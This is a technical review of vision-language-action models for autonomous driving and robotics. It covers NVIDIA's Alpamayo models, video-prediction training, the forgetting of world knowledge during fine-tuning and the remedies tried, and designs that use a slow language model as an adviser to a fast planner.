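Training runs in three stages after the backbone is ready. First, the backbone learns to write each trajectory as 128 tokens, two for each moment, while a separate flow-matching head learns to produce the same trajectory as continuous values. Only the flow-matching head plans the path when the car is driving. The tokens are there so that explanations and movements share one training sequence, and NVIDIA blocks the head's errors from changing the backbone. Second, the team fine-tunes the model on 700,000 video segments with explanations. Third, it applies reinforcement learning with three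 rewards:

- A large reasoning model compares the explanation with the one in the dataset and gives it 0 to 5 points.
- A rule-based program checks whether the movement matches the explanation, and gives 1 point or none.
- A trajectory score penalises distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerky motion.

The table gives NVIDIA's results for a version with half a billion parameters. The error is for the model's most likely trajectory.

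| Rewards used | Error (m) | Explanation score | Match with movement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Explanation | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Explanation and match | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| All three | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the explanations greatly improved their grades, but the model's movements matched them less often. A team that checked only the explanations would have thought the whole model had improved. Rewarding matches between movements and explanations fixed this, but a match doesn't prove that the explanation caused the movement, which would take separate experiments to test.

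The paper's main claim is a 12% improvement in planning on difficult scenes. This result comes from the same small model and is based on the error of the best of six proposed trajectories, a more lenient measure than the error of the single trajectory a car would have to drive. The error was 0.994 metres for a model trained only on trajectories and 0.868 metres for the model with explanations. A third model, which named its manoeuvre in a few fixed terms such as "gentle decelerate" but explained nothing, reached 0.928 metres. So roughly half of the gain came from naming the manoeuvre, and the causal explanation added the rest. On ordinary scenes, the gain over training on trajectories alone was about 5%.

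In simulation, the share of runs in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. NVIDIA also claims a 25% reduction in close encounters, but this was a fall from 4% to 3% of 75 scenes, with margins of error of two to three percentage points. The distance driven between at-fault incidents barely changed. Other road users in these tests followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. The scoring left out incidents after the car had strayed more than four metres from the recorded route, because the simulated images become unreliable there. NVIDIA also drove a test car through city streets without human intervention, but its account doesn't include the distance or number of trips.

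Writing the 40-token explanation took 70 of the whole cycle's 99 milliseconds. The version without explanations took 29 milliseconds.

The next two releases were larger. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) announced Alpamayo 1.5 in March, with a newer backbone and support for different numbers of cameras and for navigation commands in plain language. According to the model's public description, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), it has 8.2 billion parameters in the backbone and 2.3 billion in the action head, and its training data include 80,000 hours of driving and 3 million explanations. The description also repeats the 12% improvement from the earlier paper as if it applied to the new model. The page still contains a note for staff to update the number once they have results for the 10-billion-parameter version, with a reminder not to publish.

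NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) describes the current model, released in August. The model has a backbone of 32 billion parameters and accepts input from up to seven cameras covering all directions. Its training data grew to about 115,000 hours and 3.7 million explanations. It can also name high-level manoeuvres such as yielding or changing lane, answer questions about the scene and mark the objects it refers to.

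Tripling the model's size barely improved its trajectories. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 2 Super had a best-of-six error of 0.911 metres on 1,434 difficult samples, compared with 0.916 metres for its 10-billion-parameter predecessor, now called "Alpamayo 1.5 Nano". The simulation score rose from 1.37 ± 0.10 to 1.50 ± 0.13, but the ranges overlap. Language improved more clearly, with the LingoQA score rising from 74.2 to 79.2. On NVIDIA's own test of reasoning about driving, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433 and its predecessor 0.414, but OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502.

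These scores also depend heavily on the test set-up. Alpamayo 1.5 has a simulation score of 0.81 on 910 scenes in its own description, but 1.37 on 913 scenes in the later comparison. Comparing Alpamayo with another system therefore requires running both under the same settings.

In NVIDIA's measurement, Alpamayo 2 Super used about 72 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre processor, so it is a poor fit for a car's computer. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* suggests using it offline to teach smaller models that run in the vehicle. The announcement also introduces AlpaGym, software for closed-loop reinforcement learning in a simulator where other traffic can react to the model's driving.

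### The same design in a household robot

Alpamayo follows π0.5, a 2025 robot model from the American company Physical Intelligence, in using action tokens during training and a flow-matching head when the model runs. The backbone of π0.5 is a VLM of about 3 billion parameters, much smaller than the one in Alpamayo 2 Super. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on demonstrations from several kinds of robot and on images and questions from the web. When it runs, π0.5 first writes the next small task in words, such as picking up a plate, and its action head then generates about one second of arm movement at a time.

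Physical Intelligence tested the robots on tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, and reported that they often succeeded. The company has since released newer versions. A robot that handles a plate slowly or clumsily usually does little harm, so it is easier to run many real trials with these robots than with a car at a junction.

### Learning from future video instead

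Every system described so far learns to drive mainly from recorded actions. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Yinwang, argues that these actions provide far too little information to train a model with billions of parameters. A three-second trajectory with six points contains twelve numbers, while a single camera frame of 256 by 144 pixels contains about 110,000. A model trained to predict only those twelve numbers can do well by learning a few shortcuts, without ever learning how the scene works.

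The proposed remedy is to train the model to predict images as well as actions. To predict the next frame, it must estimate how quickly the gap to the car ahead is closing and how the view shifts when its own car turns. This training needs no manual labels, because the next frame is already in the recording. The case against relying on language is strongest for this kind of motion. Text can include the rule that drivers must leave room for cyclists, but it contains almost nothing about how a cyclist wobbles before swerving round a pothole, which appears repeatedly in a fleet's video.

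The team tested the idea with two pretrained backbones of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It trained each on up to 70 million frames of its own data, with and without image prediction. The image prediction is only for training, so the car can skip it while driving. For comparison, the team trained two versions of TransFuser, a driving network without a language model. The table gives the average displacement error in metres on 100 difficult scenes.

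| Model | 70,000 frames | 700,000 frames | 70 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3, actions only | 2.85 | 1.54 | 1.48 |
| Emu3, actions and images | 2.75 | 1.60 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, actions only | 3.15 | 1.42 | 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, actions and images | 2.53 | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| TransFuser, 50 million parameters | 2.59 | 1.75 | 1.26 |
| TransFuser, 7 billion parameters | 2.58 | 2.14 | 1.22 |

The claim that action-only training soon reaches a ceiling is well supported for the Emu3 backbone but doubtful for Qwen2.5-VL. Trained on actions alone, the 8-billion-parameter Emu3 model barely improved when its training data grew a hundredfold from 700,000 frames, and it ended up behind a TransFuser with 50 million parameters. Adding image prediction cut its error by 29%. The Qwen model kept improving on actions alone, and at the largest scale image prediction reduced its error by only 4%, although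 it also reduced collisions by 16%. At the middle scale, image prediction slightly increased the Emu3 model's error and increased the Qwen model's collisions.

Image prediction also helped models transfer between datasets. Some models that trained first on actions in nuPlan, a large set of mostly ordinary driving, did worse afterwards on NAVSIM, a smaller test with more unusual manoeuvres, apparently because they had learned patterns specific to nuPlan. Training first on nuPlan consistently helped the models that also predicted images.

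Both backbones had already learned from text before the experiment started, so these results don't compare video with language directly. The closest test of language is between Qwen2.5-VL and the large TransFuser, whose image encoder learned from pictures without text. Trained on actions alone, the Qwen model had the lower error at the largest scale, 1.11 metres against 1.22, and about a third fewer collisions. The two networks differ in many other ways, so this only suggests that the language model's earlier training helped.

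Alpamayo's explanations also help with the same shortage, since a 40-token sentence can supply the reason for a recorded stop, which the trajectory leaves out. Video prediction doesn't supply such reasons. A model could predict perfectly that cars stop when a worker raises a paddle and still have no basis for deciding whether a passer-by with the same paddle has any authority. Language looks hard to replace for learning these reasons, though video is probably better for learning how things move.

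DriveVLA-W0 also compares action heads. On the small NAVSIM dataset, action tokens did worst and a head that calculates the trajectory directly did best. On 70 million frames the order reversed, with an error of 1.01 metres for tokens, 1.04 for flow matching and 1.12 for direct calculation. Tokens also led to about a quarter fewer collisions than flow matching. The team thinks flow matching learns too slowly from such varied data. NVIDIA, also using a very large dataset, found flow matching better, but it used a different token scheme and judged the result partly on comfort and simulated driving. Neither result settles which head a new project should choose, so a team with its own data would do well to train both.

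A direct test of the two training signals would fine-tune the same backbone in four ways: on actions alone, with explanations, with video prediction, and with both. It would need scenes that depend on a rule, such as a flagger at a red light, and scenes that depend on motion, such as a cyclist about to swerve. An average over ordinary traffic would mostly measure how well the model handles motion.

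## Keeping the knowledge while training on vehicle and robot data

Fine-tuning a VLM on driving logs can erase its knowledge of flaggers and other things that rarely appear in the logs. This catastrophic forgetting is easy to miss because the fine-tuned model may drive better than before on ordinary roads.

### Why training on actions overwrites a backbone

Each training step changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the error on recorded actions, L_action. Suppose L_old is the model's error on an older skill, such as reading traffic signs, and η is the size of the step. One step then changes the older error by approximately

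ΔL_old ≈ −η ∇L_old · ∇L_action

where ∇L, the gradient, lists how fast an error changes with each parameter. Take a model with two parameters, an action gradient of (2, 1), a sign-reading gradient of (1, −3) and η = 0.01. The step lowers the action error by about 0.05 and raises the sign-reading error by 0.01. That is a tiny loss, but a training run has tens of thousands of steps, and nothing in it measures L_old. The older skill survives only if the action data also need it, or if the steps happen to leave it alone.

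A model needs surprisingly little language to predict the actions in its training data. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* that a robot demonstration has many frames and movements but only one instruction. If every recording of a certain kitchen comes with the instruction "open the drawer", the model can predict the movement from the picture alone, so it can ignore the words and predict just as well.

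A new action head adds to the damage because its parameters start out random and its early errors pass back into the backbone. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), an untrained head can harm the VLM's knowledge and slow training.

### Lost knowledge or lost answers

In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small VLMs on robot data and tested them on general questions about images. Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%.

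Yu and colleagues conclude from the near-zero POPE score that the training overwrote the model's understanding of images, but the score is too low to show that. A model that couldn't see the images but answered "yes" or "no" at random would get about 50%. A score near zero almost certainly means that the model no longer gave usable answers. (Some researchers report POPE as an F1 score, on which a model that always answers "no" gets zero. That would also be a failure in how the model answers.) The model may have lost its understanding of images too, but POPE can't measure that without usable answers.

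Some of a VLM's knowledge seems to survive training on robot data. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compared the VLM PaliGemma with π0.5, the household-robot model built on it. Accuracy on VQAv2, a general test of questions about images, was 53.8% for PaliGemma and 8.2% for π0.5. When asked to describe a scene, π0.5 no longer produced full sentences, but its fragments, such as "Kitchen pan" and "Robot", were still relevant.

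A test that asks for a movement avoids this problem. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) asked OpenVLA, an open robot model with 7 billion parameters, to put a carrot on the board showing a named symbol. The carrot and the movement hardly varied, so the difficulty was in recognising the symbol. For comparison, they asked the VLM that OpenVLA was built from whether the board was there and whether it was on the left, in the centre or on the right. The last column of the table gives results for a version of OpenVLA trained with a remedy described below.

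| Symbol on the board | Original VLM | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with visual teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Odd or even number | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Laundry symbol | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Shape | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Traffic sign | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Arrow | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Weather icon | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Public information sign | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

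With three possible positions, chance is about one third, so OpenVLA did no better than guessing on traffic signs, arrows, weather and public information. Poor motor control can't explain this, because the same arm with the same carrot succeeded 69% of the time when the boards differed in colour. Kachaev and colleagues suspect that the model kept its knowledge of colour because robot demonstrations use colour constantly, while they hardly ever contain a weather icon. By the same logic, a VLM trained on ordinary driving should keep its concept of a brake light but lose its concept of a flagger's paddle, which is a problem for anyone who chose a VLM to handle rare scenes.

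Evidence from driving is thinner. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, collected 1,000 images of unusual road scenes from about 200,000 candidates. They gave each element e of a scene a rarity score

r(e) = log((N + α)/(nₑ + α))

where N is the number of images, nₑ is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant. Leaving α aside and using natural logarithms, something present in half of 200,000 images scores 0.7, while geese that appear in 10 of them score 9.9. The researchers added up the scores in each image, corrected for long lists of objects and checked the top-ranking scenes by hand.

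Mao and colleagues report substantial forgetting across the driving models they tested. In one example, RecogDrive missed kerbs and rocks that its base model, InternVL3-8B, had recognised, and planned an unsafe path. A language model graded most of this test by reading the driving models' descriptions, so a model that had only become worse at describing scenes would also score lower. Worse description is a less likely explanation for the unsafe path, though that was a selected example. On another test, CausalDriveBench, models scored between 2 and 34 points lower after fine-tuning on driving data.

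### A robot, three cards and an emoji

The cleanest experiment separates knowledge from movement by design. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?*, gave a simulated robot arm a cube, three cards with printed emojis and an instruction to put the cube on one of them. Emojis are everywhere on the web, but fewer than 5% of the emoji concepts appeared in the instructions of the robot data. The VLM could identify about 89% of the emojis that the team held back for testing. They split the result into two factors:

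overall success = execution × recognition

Execution is the share of trials in which the cube ends up on any card, and recognition is the share of those in which it is the right card. The team then ran a simpler version on a real arm, which had to touch the named emoji. These are the real-arm results, on emojis absent from the final training demonstrations:

| Training method | Execution | Recognition |
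|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30/30 | 11/30 |
| Frozen VLM | 28/30 | 20/28 |
| Mixed with image questions | 30/30 | 26/30 |
| Action tokens | 30/30 | 10/30 |
| Latent actions | 30/30 | 24/30 |

The baseline arm touched a card every time, so a test that scored only movement would have rated it perfect. But it picked the right card about as often as random choice among three cards would. If it chose at random whenever it couldn't identify the emoji, it could identify about 5% of them.

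Three of the methods did much better, but with about 30 trials each, the differences between those three may be due to chance. Latent actions are learned codes that summarise the coming movement, and the model predicts them alongside the movement itself.

### Freezing the backbone

Freezing the VLM's parameters and training only the new parts preserves the VLM's knowledge exactly and takes less compute, but the robot may not learn to move. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, 2025) reports 0% success with a frozen VLM backbone. The researchers' explanation is that VLMs have never trained on robot data, so their internal features leave out what a controller needs. Kachaev and colleagues froze only OpenVLA's image encoder, and success fell from between 23% and 81% to between 1% and 5% across all their test conditions.

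This seems to contradict the frozen VLM's success in the emoji test, but Zhang and colleagues use "frozen" loosely. Their "frozen" models either skipped the long robot pretraining or went through it with only small added matrices being trained, and some then had the whole network trained further. Even so, they needed about 20,000 training steps to learn a simple pick-and-place movement that the baseline learned in 2,000 to 5,000. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the approach would work for difficult movements.

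The small added matrices come from a technique called LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-16 correction has 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Mao and colleagues found that driving models trained with LoRA or partial freezing forgot less than fully fine-tuned models but did worse on the driving tasks. They prefer to leave the weights unchanged and select different learned prompts according to visibility, traffic and the question asked. They also found that training on one dataset caused more forgetting than training on the same amount of data from many sources, a finding developers can easily act on.

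LoRA limits the form of the changes made to a model but does not guarantee that they are harmless. Kachaev and colleagues used LoRA for all their fine-tuning and still measured a drop in accuracy. A simple classifier that used OpenVLA's internal features to sort photographs into 100 categories was right 79.9% of the time before fine-tuning and 77.5% after it. This small drop again suggests that a model can keep much of its visual information even after losing the ability to use it.

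### Mixing in images and text

If nothing in the training measures the old skills, developers can put some of the old material back. In mixed training, also called co-training, the model alternates between recorded actions and ordinary questions about images, and training reduces a weighted sum of the two errors:

L = L_action + λ·L_text

The cost is more data, more computing and a ratio to tune. RT-2 already trained this way in 2023.

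Researchers disagree about how well mixed training works. Yu and colleagues mixed robot data and image questions in equal parts, but scores on general image tests still collapsed. π0.5, which also had mixed training, scored 8.2% on VQAv2. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, however, calls the method effective if the ratio is tuned carefully, although the purpose of that paper is to do without it. Mixed training also had the highest recognition score in the emoji test.

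Part of the disagreement is about what to measure: Yu and colleagues scored answers to general questions, while Zhang and colleagues scored whether a robot touched the right card. A model could pass one test and fail the other. The failure in *TwinBrainVLA* is still odd, because a model that spends half its training answering questions should at least remember how to answer them. The weights on the two errors or the size of the training steps might be responsible. One ratio on two small models is weak evidence that the method fails, particularly in a paper that proposes an alternative. The π0.5 figure is also hard to interpret, because the comparison doesn't separate the effect of mixed training from that of any later training on robot tasks alone.

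In the emoji experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds of added question. Asking the model to identify plain emoji images did not improve recognition on the robot. Recognition did improve when the questions showed printed emojis on the table, in the same kind of scene where the arm would work. So for a car, clean pictures of a STOP/SLOW paddle from a manual would probably help little, and questions about paddles in dashboard images, at realistic distances and in bad light, would help more.

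This evidence is limited because the added questions were all about emojis, which were also the subject of the test. Mixed training may protect the knowledge that developers think to include without reliably protecting the rest, and VLMs were attractive mainly because they contain knowledge that no developer would think to list.

### Replaying old robot tasks

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) measures how much models forget earlier robot tasks when they learn tasks one after another. Its title therefore only appears to contradict the findings above. The researchers trained π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 on sequences of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark and measured how far success on the earlier tasks fell. They did not ask the models about images or signs, so a model that had forgotten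 every traffic sign could still show no loss on this test.

Resistance to forgetting also depends on replay, which means mixing some data from each earlier task into later training. With 20% of the old data, GR00T lost about 3 percentage points on earlier tasks and π0 gained slightly, while a small network without pretraining lost 25 points. With 2%, the pretrained models lost 10 to 20 points. Without replay, π0 lost 70 points and GR00T lost 75 on one group of tasks.

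Two other findings do bear on a VLM's knowledge. When researchers combined parts of π0 from before and after training on a new task, using the later backbone, which came from the VLM, did more harm than using the later action head, so most of the forgetting was in the backbone. π0 also regained its best score on a forgotten task in 6% to 10% of the original training steps, while the small network usually needed more steps than it had the first time. π0 evidently retained some of what it seemed to have forgotten, at least for robot skills.

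### Blocking gradients from the action head

Knowledge insulation, the method of Driess and colleagues, addresses the damage that a randomly initialized action head can do to the backbone. Suppose the backbone correctly outputs h = 1, and the head multiplies h by w to get the action, which should also be 1. A trained head would have w = 1, but a new one might have w = −0.5, which gives an action of −0.5 and a squared error of 2.25. The gradient of that error with respect to h is 2 × (−1.5) × (−0.5) = 1.5, so a training step of size 0.1 moves h from its correct value of 1 to 0.85, even though the error came from the head.

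Insulation puts a stop-gradient between the two. This operation passes the backbone's values to the head unchanged but treats them as constants when training calculates the corrections. *FineART* (2026), which describes a two-armed robot model, writes out the result layer by layer. The head takes information from the backbone and the backbone takes none from the head, so once the stop-gradient is in place

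∂L_flow/∂θ_VLM = 0

where L_flow is the error of the flow-matching head and θ_VLM stands for the backbone's parameters. The backbone must still learn something about movement, or it would be as useless as a frozen one. It does so by predicting action tokens, and Driess and colleagues add image-and-text data as well. When the robot runs, it uses only the flow-matching head.

In the paper's illustration, a robot is told to put a spoon in a bin. π0, which has the same kind of head but no insulation, grabs a piece of rubbish instead, while the insulated model follows the instruction. Driess and colleagues also report faster training. *LabVLA* (2026), a model for laboratory robots, adopted the method because errors from the head made the backbone worse at following instructions and at locating rare instruments. NVIDIA's Alpamayo blocks the head's errors in the same way.

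Insulation protects the VLM's knowledge less fully than its name suggests. It prevents damage from the head, but training on action data still rewards little of what the VLM knew. π0-FAST, a sister model that learns from action tokens alone, has no such head, yet Aissi and colleagues measured its VQAv2 accuracy at 9.9%. In the emoji test, action tokens did no better than the baseline, though Zhang and colleagues used a simpler kind of token and no stop-gradient. Much of the preservation in an insulated model probably comes from the image-and-text data, while the stop-gradient keeps the head from undoing it.

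### A visual teacher or a second backbone

Kachaev and colleagues tried to hold the model's visual features in place. During fine-tuning, they compared OpenVLA's features for each patch of the image with those of a frozen vision network, C-RADIOv3, and added a penalty for differences:

L = L_action + 0.2·L_align

Here L_align is the negative of the average cosine similarity between the two sets of features. The teacher is an outside network with no language component, so the method does not restore the original VLM. It adds almost no computation, because the teacher's features can be calculated in advance. The success rate with unfamiliar objects rose from 49% to 61%, and results improved in most other conditions.

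In the table of symbols, the visual teacher raised the scores for colour and shape, but scores for traffic signs stayed at chance and those for weather icons fell slightly. The teacher represents only what things look like, so it can help the model keep telling a triangle from a circle but can't teach it that a red triangle pointing down means "stop" in Japan.

*TwinBrainVLA* preserves the original VLM by running two copies of it, one frozen and one trainable. At each layer, the trainable copy can draw on the frozen copy's internal values as well as its own, and a stop-gradient prevents training from changing the frozen copy. Only the trainable copy feeds the action head.

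On four simulated tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, the twin model based on Qwen3-VL-4B succeeded 64.5% of the time, compared with 55.2% for a single copy. Extra size explains only part of the gain, since a single model with 8 billion parameters reached 56.3% and two copies, both trainable, reached 58.8%. On a real arm with blocks of unfamiliar colours, the twin model succeeded in 15 of 30 trials and the single model in 9 of 30, too few trials for a firm conclusion.

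Keeping a frozen copy means storing and running a second backbone on a vehicle computer that may struggle with one. Yu and colleagues have made a first attempt to distil the pair into a single model, with some improvement over ordinary training. They haven't shown that rare knowledge is passed on. The frozen copy certainly retains it, but test tasks such as putting a spoon on a towel don't require it.

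### Merging the parameters afterwards

Aissi and colleagues start from a control model that has already forgotten. For each weight matrix, they subtract the original VLM's values from the control model's, which gives the total change Δ that robot training made. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits Δ into simple components ranked by size, and the merged model keeps an adjustable share αₖ of each:

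W_merged = W_VLM + Σₖ αₖ·σₖ·uₖ·vₖᵀ

Each σₖ is the size of a component, and uₖ and vₖ are its directions. Setting every α to 0 gives the VLM, and setting every α to 1 gives the control model. A short training run sets the α values so that the resulting model captions images like the VLM and produces actions like the control model. The method has about 380,000 α values, compared with some 3 billion parameters in the backbone.

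For π0.5, accuracy on VQAv2 rose from 8.2% to 48.7%, close to PaliGemma's 53.8%. Success rates on three groups of simulated tasks went from 88%, 90% and 96% to 89%, 88% and 93%. Accuracy recovered less on questions about robot scenes. On questions about an object's attributes, for example, it recovered to only 19.5%, against 32.4% for PaliGemma. A simple average of π0-FAST and PaliGemma scored only 21.7% on VQAv2 and completed no tasks.

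The method works without access to the original training data, which is useful for a team building on somebody else's model. It requires both sets of parameters and a shared architecture. All the tests were in simulation, on models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, and none involved driving.

Nobody has shown that the recovered knowledge changes how a robot moves. The merged model can answer questions again and can still move, but π0.5 could already do the robot tasks before the merge, so these scores don't test this. A merged driving model might explain a flagger's authority correctly and still drive past the flagger exactly as it did before.

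### A before-and-after test

A builder can use test scenes to measure how much world knowledge a model has lost in a particular training run. The builder has to choose these scenes before training starts and keep them out of all training data. The scenes work best in pairs that differ in one meaningful detail, such as a STOP paddle versus a SLOW paddle, or a flagger versus a passer-by in an orange jacket. Some pairs should depend on things that are common in driving data, such as brake lights. If the model fails on those too, the problem is more general than forgotten world knowledge.

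The builder then runs the original VLM and each saved version of the control model on the same scenes, and scores them in separate ways:

- **Free answers.** The model answers a question in its own words.
- **Forced choices.** The builder compares the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no", whatever it would have written. Guessing scores 50%, so a lost habit of answering no longer looks like blindness. If training has ruined the text output altogether, a small classifier on the backbone's internal features can take its place, provided that the builder trains it in the same way for every version and tests it on different scenes.
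- **Actions.** For the control models only, the builder records whether the car completes any sensible manoeuvre and, separately, whether it is the right one for the scene, as in the emoji test.

| Result after training | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Only free answers get worse | Lost habit of answering | Some question-and-answer data, if the car has to explain itself |
| Forced choices get worse, and actions are wrong | Lost knowledge | Mixed training on road images, insulation, or a frozen second copy |
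| Forced choices hold up, but actions are wrong | Knowledge that doesn't reach the action | Action data in which the detail decides the manoeuvre |

Because both versions are tested on the same scenes, the builder can count the changes. Suppose that out of 300 independent scenes the model gets 40 wrong that it used to get right, and 15 right that it used to get wrong. The net loss is 25 scenes, or 8.3 percentage points. There are 55 changes in total, and dividing 25 by the square root of 55 gives 3.4. A value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. The builder needs to count each kind of knowledge separately, because an average over OpenVLA's eight kinds of symbol would have hidden that the model kept its knowledge of colours and lost its knowledge of traffic signs. The builder also needs to repeat the count on the compressed version that will run in the car, because compression changes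 the parameters again.

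## Using the language model as a separate adviser or as a teacher

Fine-tuning a VLM to drive can make it lose some of its knowledge, and the car then has to run a very large network for every new plan. Developers can avoid some of these problems by having a small, fast planner drive the car. The VLM can run alongside the planner as an adviser and send it a manoeuvre, a warning or a feature vector (a list of numbers that summarises how the VLM interprets the scene). Alternatively, developers can use the VLM only during development, as a teacher that labels recordings, finds rare scenes or trains a smaller model.

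### How old the advice is when it arrives

At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 metres each second, so advice that is 0.1 seconds old refers to a scene 2.8 metres back. At half a second the gap is 14 metres, and at two seconds it is 56 metres. Whether the delay matters depends on how much room the car has for braking. If a hazard becomes visible at distance d, a car with speed v and deceleration a can wait at most

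t = (d − v²/2a)/v

before it brakes. With firm braking of 6 metres per second squared, a car at 100 km/h needs 64 metres to stop. Debris that becomes visible at 100 metres leaves 1.3 seconds for the advice to arrive, but debris at 70 metres leaves only 0.2 seconds. At 50 km/h the same 70 metres leave almost four seconds. So an adviser is most useful for things that the car sees from far off or approaches slowly, such as roadworks on a city street. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov describes the opposite case, an object that appears from behind a parked car, where "milliseconds really matter".

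The advice is also always at least as old as the time taken to compute it, and it ages further until the next answer arrives. If a VLM takes 0.41 seconds per answer and starts on a new image as soon as it finishes the last, the image behind each answer is 0.41 seconds old when the answer arrives and 0.82 seconds old when the next one replaces it. At 100 km/h, a vehicle travels about 11 metres in 0.41 seconds and 23 metres in 0.82 seconds.

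### From DriveVLM to Senna-2

The figure of 0.41 seconds comes from Tian, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *DriveVLM*, an early slow-and-fast design from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Li Auto. Their VLM describes the scene, picks out the objects that matter, chooses among 17 kinds of manoeuvre and writes a trajectory. In DriveVLM-Dual, the version for real cars, a conventional planner uses this slow trajectory as a starting point and refines it at a much higher rate:

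W_fast = Planner(W_slow, f)

where W_slow and W_fast are the two trajectories and f stands for the planner's other inputs. The two models ran on separate chips in a test car.

In an open-loop test on nuScenes, a planner called VAD had an average error of 0.37 metres alone and 0.31 metres with the VLM's help. The share of trajectories that hit something fell from 0.14% to 0.10%. The VLM alone did worse than VAD on both measures. A much simpler planner also reached 0.31 metres with the VLM's help. Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that the design works with any planner, but it could equally mean that ordinary nuScenes scenes are too easy to reveal differences between planners. An open-loop test also can't show how a late answer from the VLM would affect the car's driving.

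Much of the engineering went into speed. In one series of tests, a VLM initially took 332 milliseconds to process the image and prompt and another 328 to write its answer. Adding a small draft model that predicts several tokens at once for the VLM to check, and cutting the vocabulary to the 1,024 most frequent words, reduced the writing time to 71 milliseconds. Processing the input still took 274, so the total only fell from 660 to 345 milliseconds. The smaller vocabulary also might not be worth the time it saves, because words for rare hazards are themselves rare and so likely to be cut.

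In *Senna* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the VLM passes a manoeuvre instead of a trajectory to an end-to-end planner, which handles all the geometry. The current version, *Senna-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), comes from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the chipmaker Horizon Robotics. Its VLM has 3 billion parameters and receives one front-camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. It chooses one of four speed decisions (accelerate, decelerate, keep speed or stop) and one of five directions. A small adapter network combines this choice with the VLM's internal features and passes the result to the planner.

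The team tested its systems in simulated reconstructions of 256 high-risk recordings. After the first stage of training, the planner caused a collision in 28.8% of them without the VLM and 14.4% with it. Sending only the manoeuvre gave 14.8%, and sending only the internal features gave 15.1%. These last differences amount to one or two recordings, so a plain manoeuvre provided nearly all of the benefit in this test. (The features did help more with open-loop accuracy.)

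The experiment doesn't show that world knowledge caused the improvement. The VLM learned its decisions from labels that software calculated from drivers' recorded movements, so it may have worked only as a second, larger driving network. Comparing it with a network of the same size that had never trained on text would help to settle this. The message can also convey very little. "Stop" can hold the car at a flagger's paddle, but none of the 20 combinations means "stay there until the flagger turns the paddle round".

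Sending good advice is no use if the planner doesn't act on it. In one simulated run, the original Senna's VLM correctly told the planner to slow down, the planner responded too late, and the car hit the vehicle in front. Song and colleagues therefore added a training stage that compares the VLM's decision d with the planned trajectory τ:

L = (1 − C)(L_planner + γ·L_VLM)

C is 1 if the trajectory matches the decision and 0 if it doesn't, and γ balances the two errors. Agreement between decision and trajectory rose from an F1 score of 0.70 to 0.76. However, when both models make the same mistake, C is 1 and the loss is zero, so training doesn't correct it.

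A last stage used reinforcement learning in simulation. It first adjusted the planner to keep a safe gap without driving too slowly, then adjusted the VLM's decisions to match the planner's improved trajectories. At-fault collisions fell to 7.7% of runs, compared with 11.1% for the original Senna, or about 20 recordings against 28. This result is encouraging but not conclusive. However, if the VLM has learned a rule that the planner's rewards omit, matching the VLM to the planner could train it to leave that rule out of its output.

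### Waymo's design

Waymo also pairs a fast sensor encoder with a slower VLM. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), both feed a third network, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. In the company's example, a vehicle is on fire and the lane beside it may be physically clear, but the VLM can send a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route.

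Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls these signals "hints". It describes VLMs as too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space to drive on their own. A separate validation layer checks every proposed trajectory before the car follows it. Neither post gives figures for how often the hints change what the car does or are wrong. Waymo also fine-tunes its VLM on driving data, so the model could still forget some of its world knowledge even though it is kept out of real-time control.

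### When advice is late, missing or contradicted

Senna-2's VLM can't keep up with the planner's ten cycles a second on a vehicle computer, so the planner reuses stored features from the VLM's last run. That is reasonable if the scene changes slowly. When advice refers to a place, the planner needs to know when the image was taken and needs a position fixed to the road, such as "stop before this crossing". An instruction like "stop in 30 metres" is wrong by 14 metres after half a second at 100 km/h.

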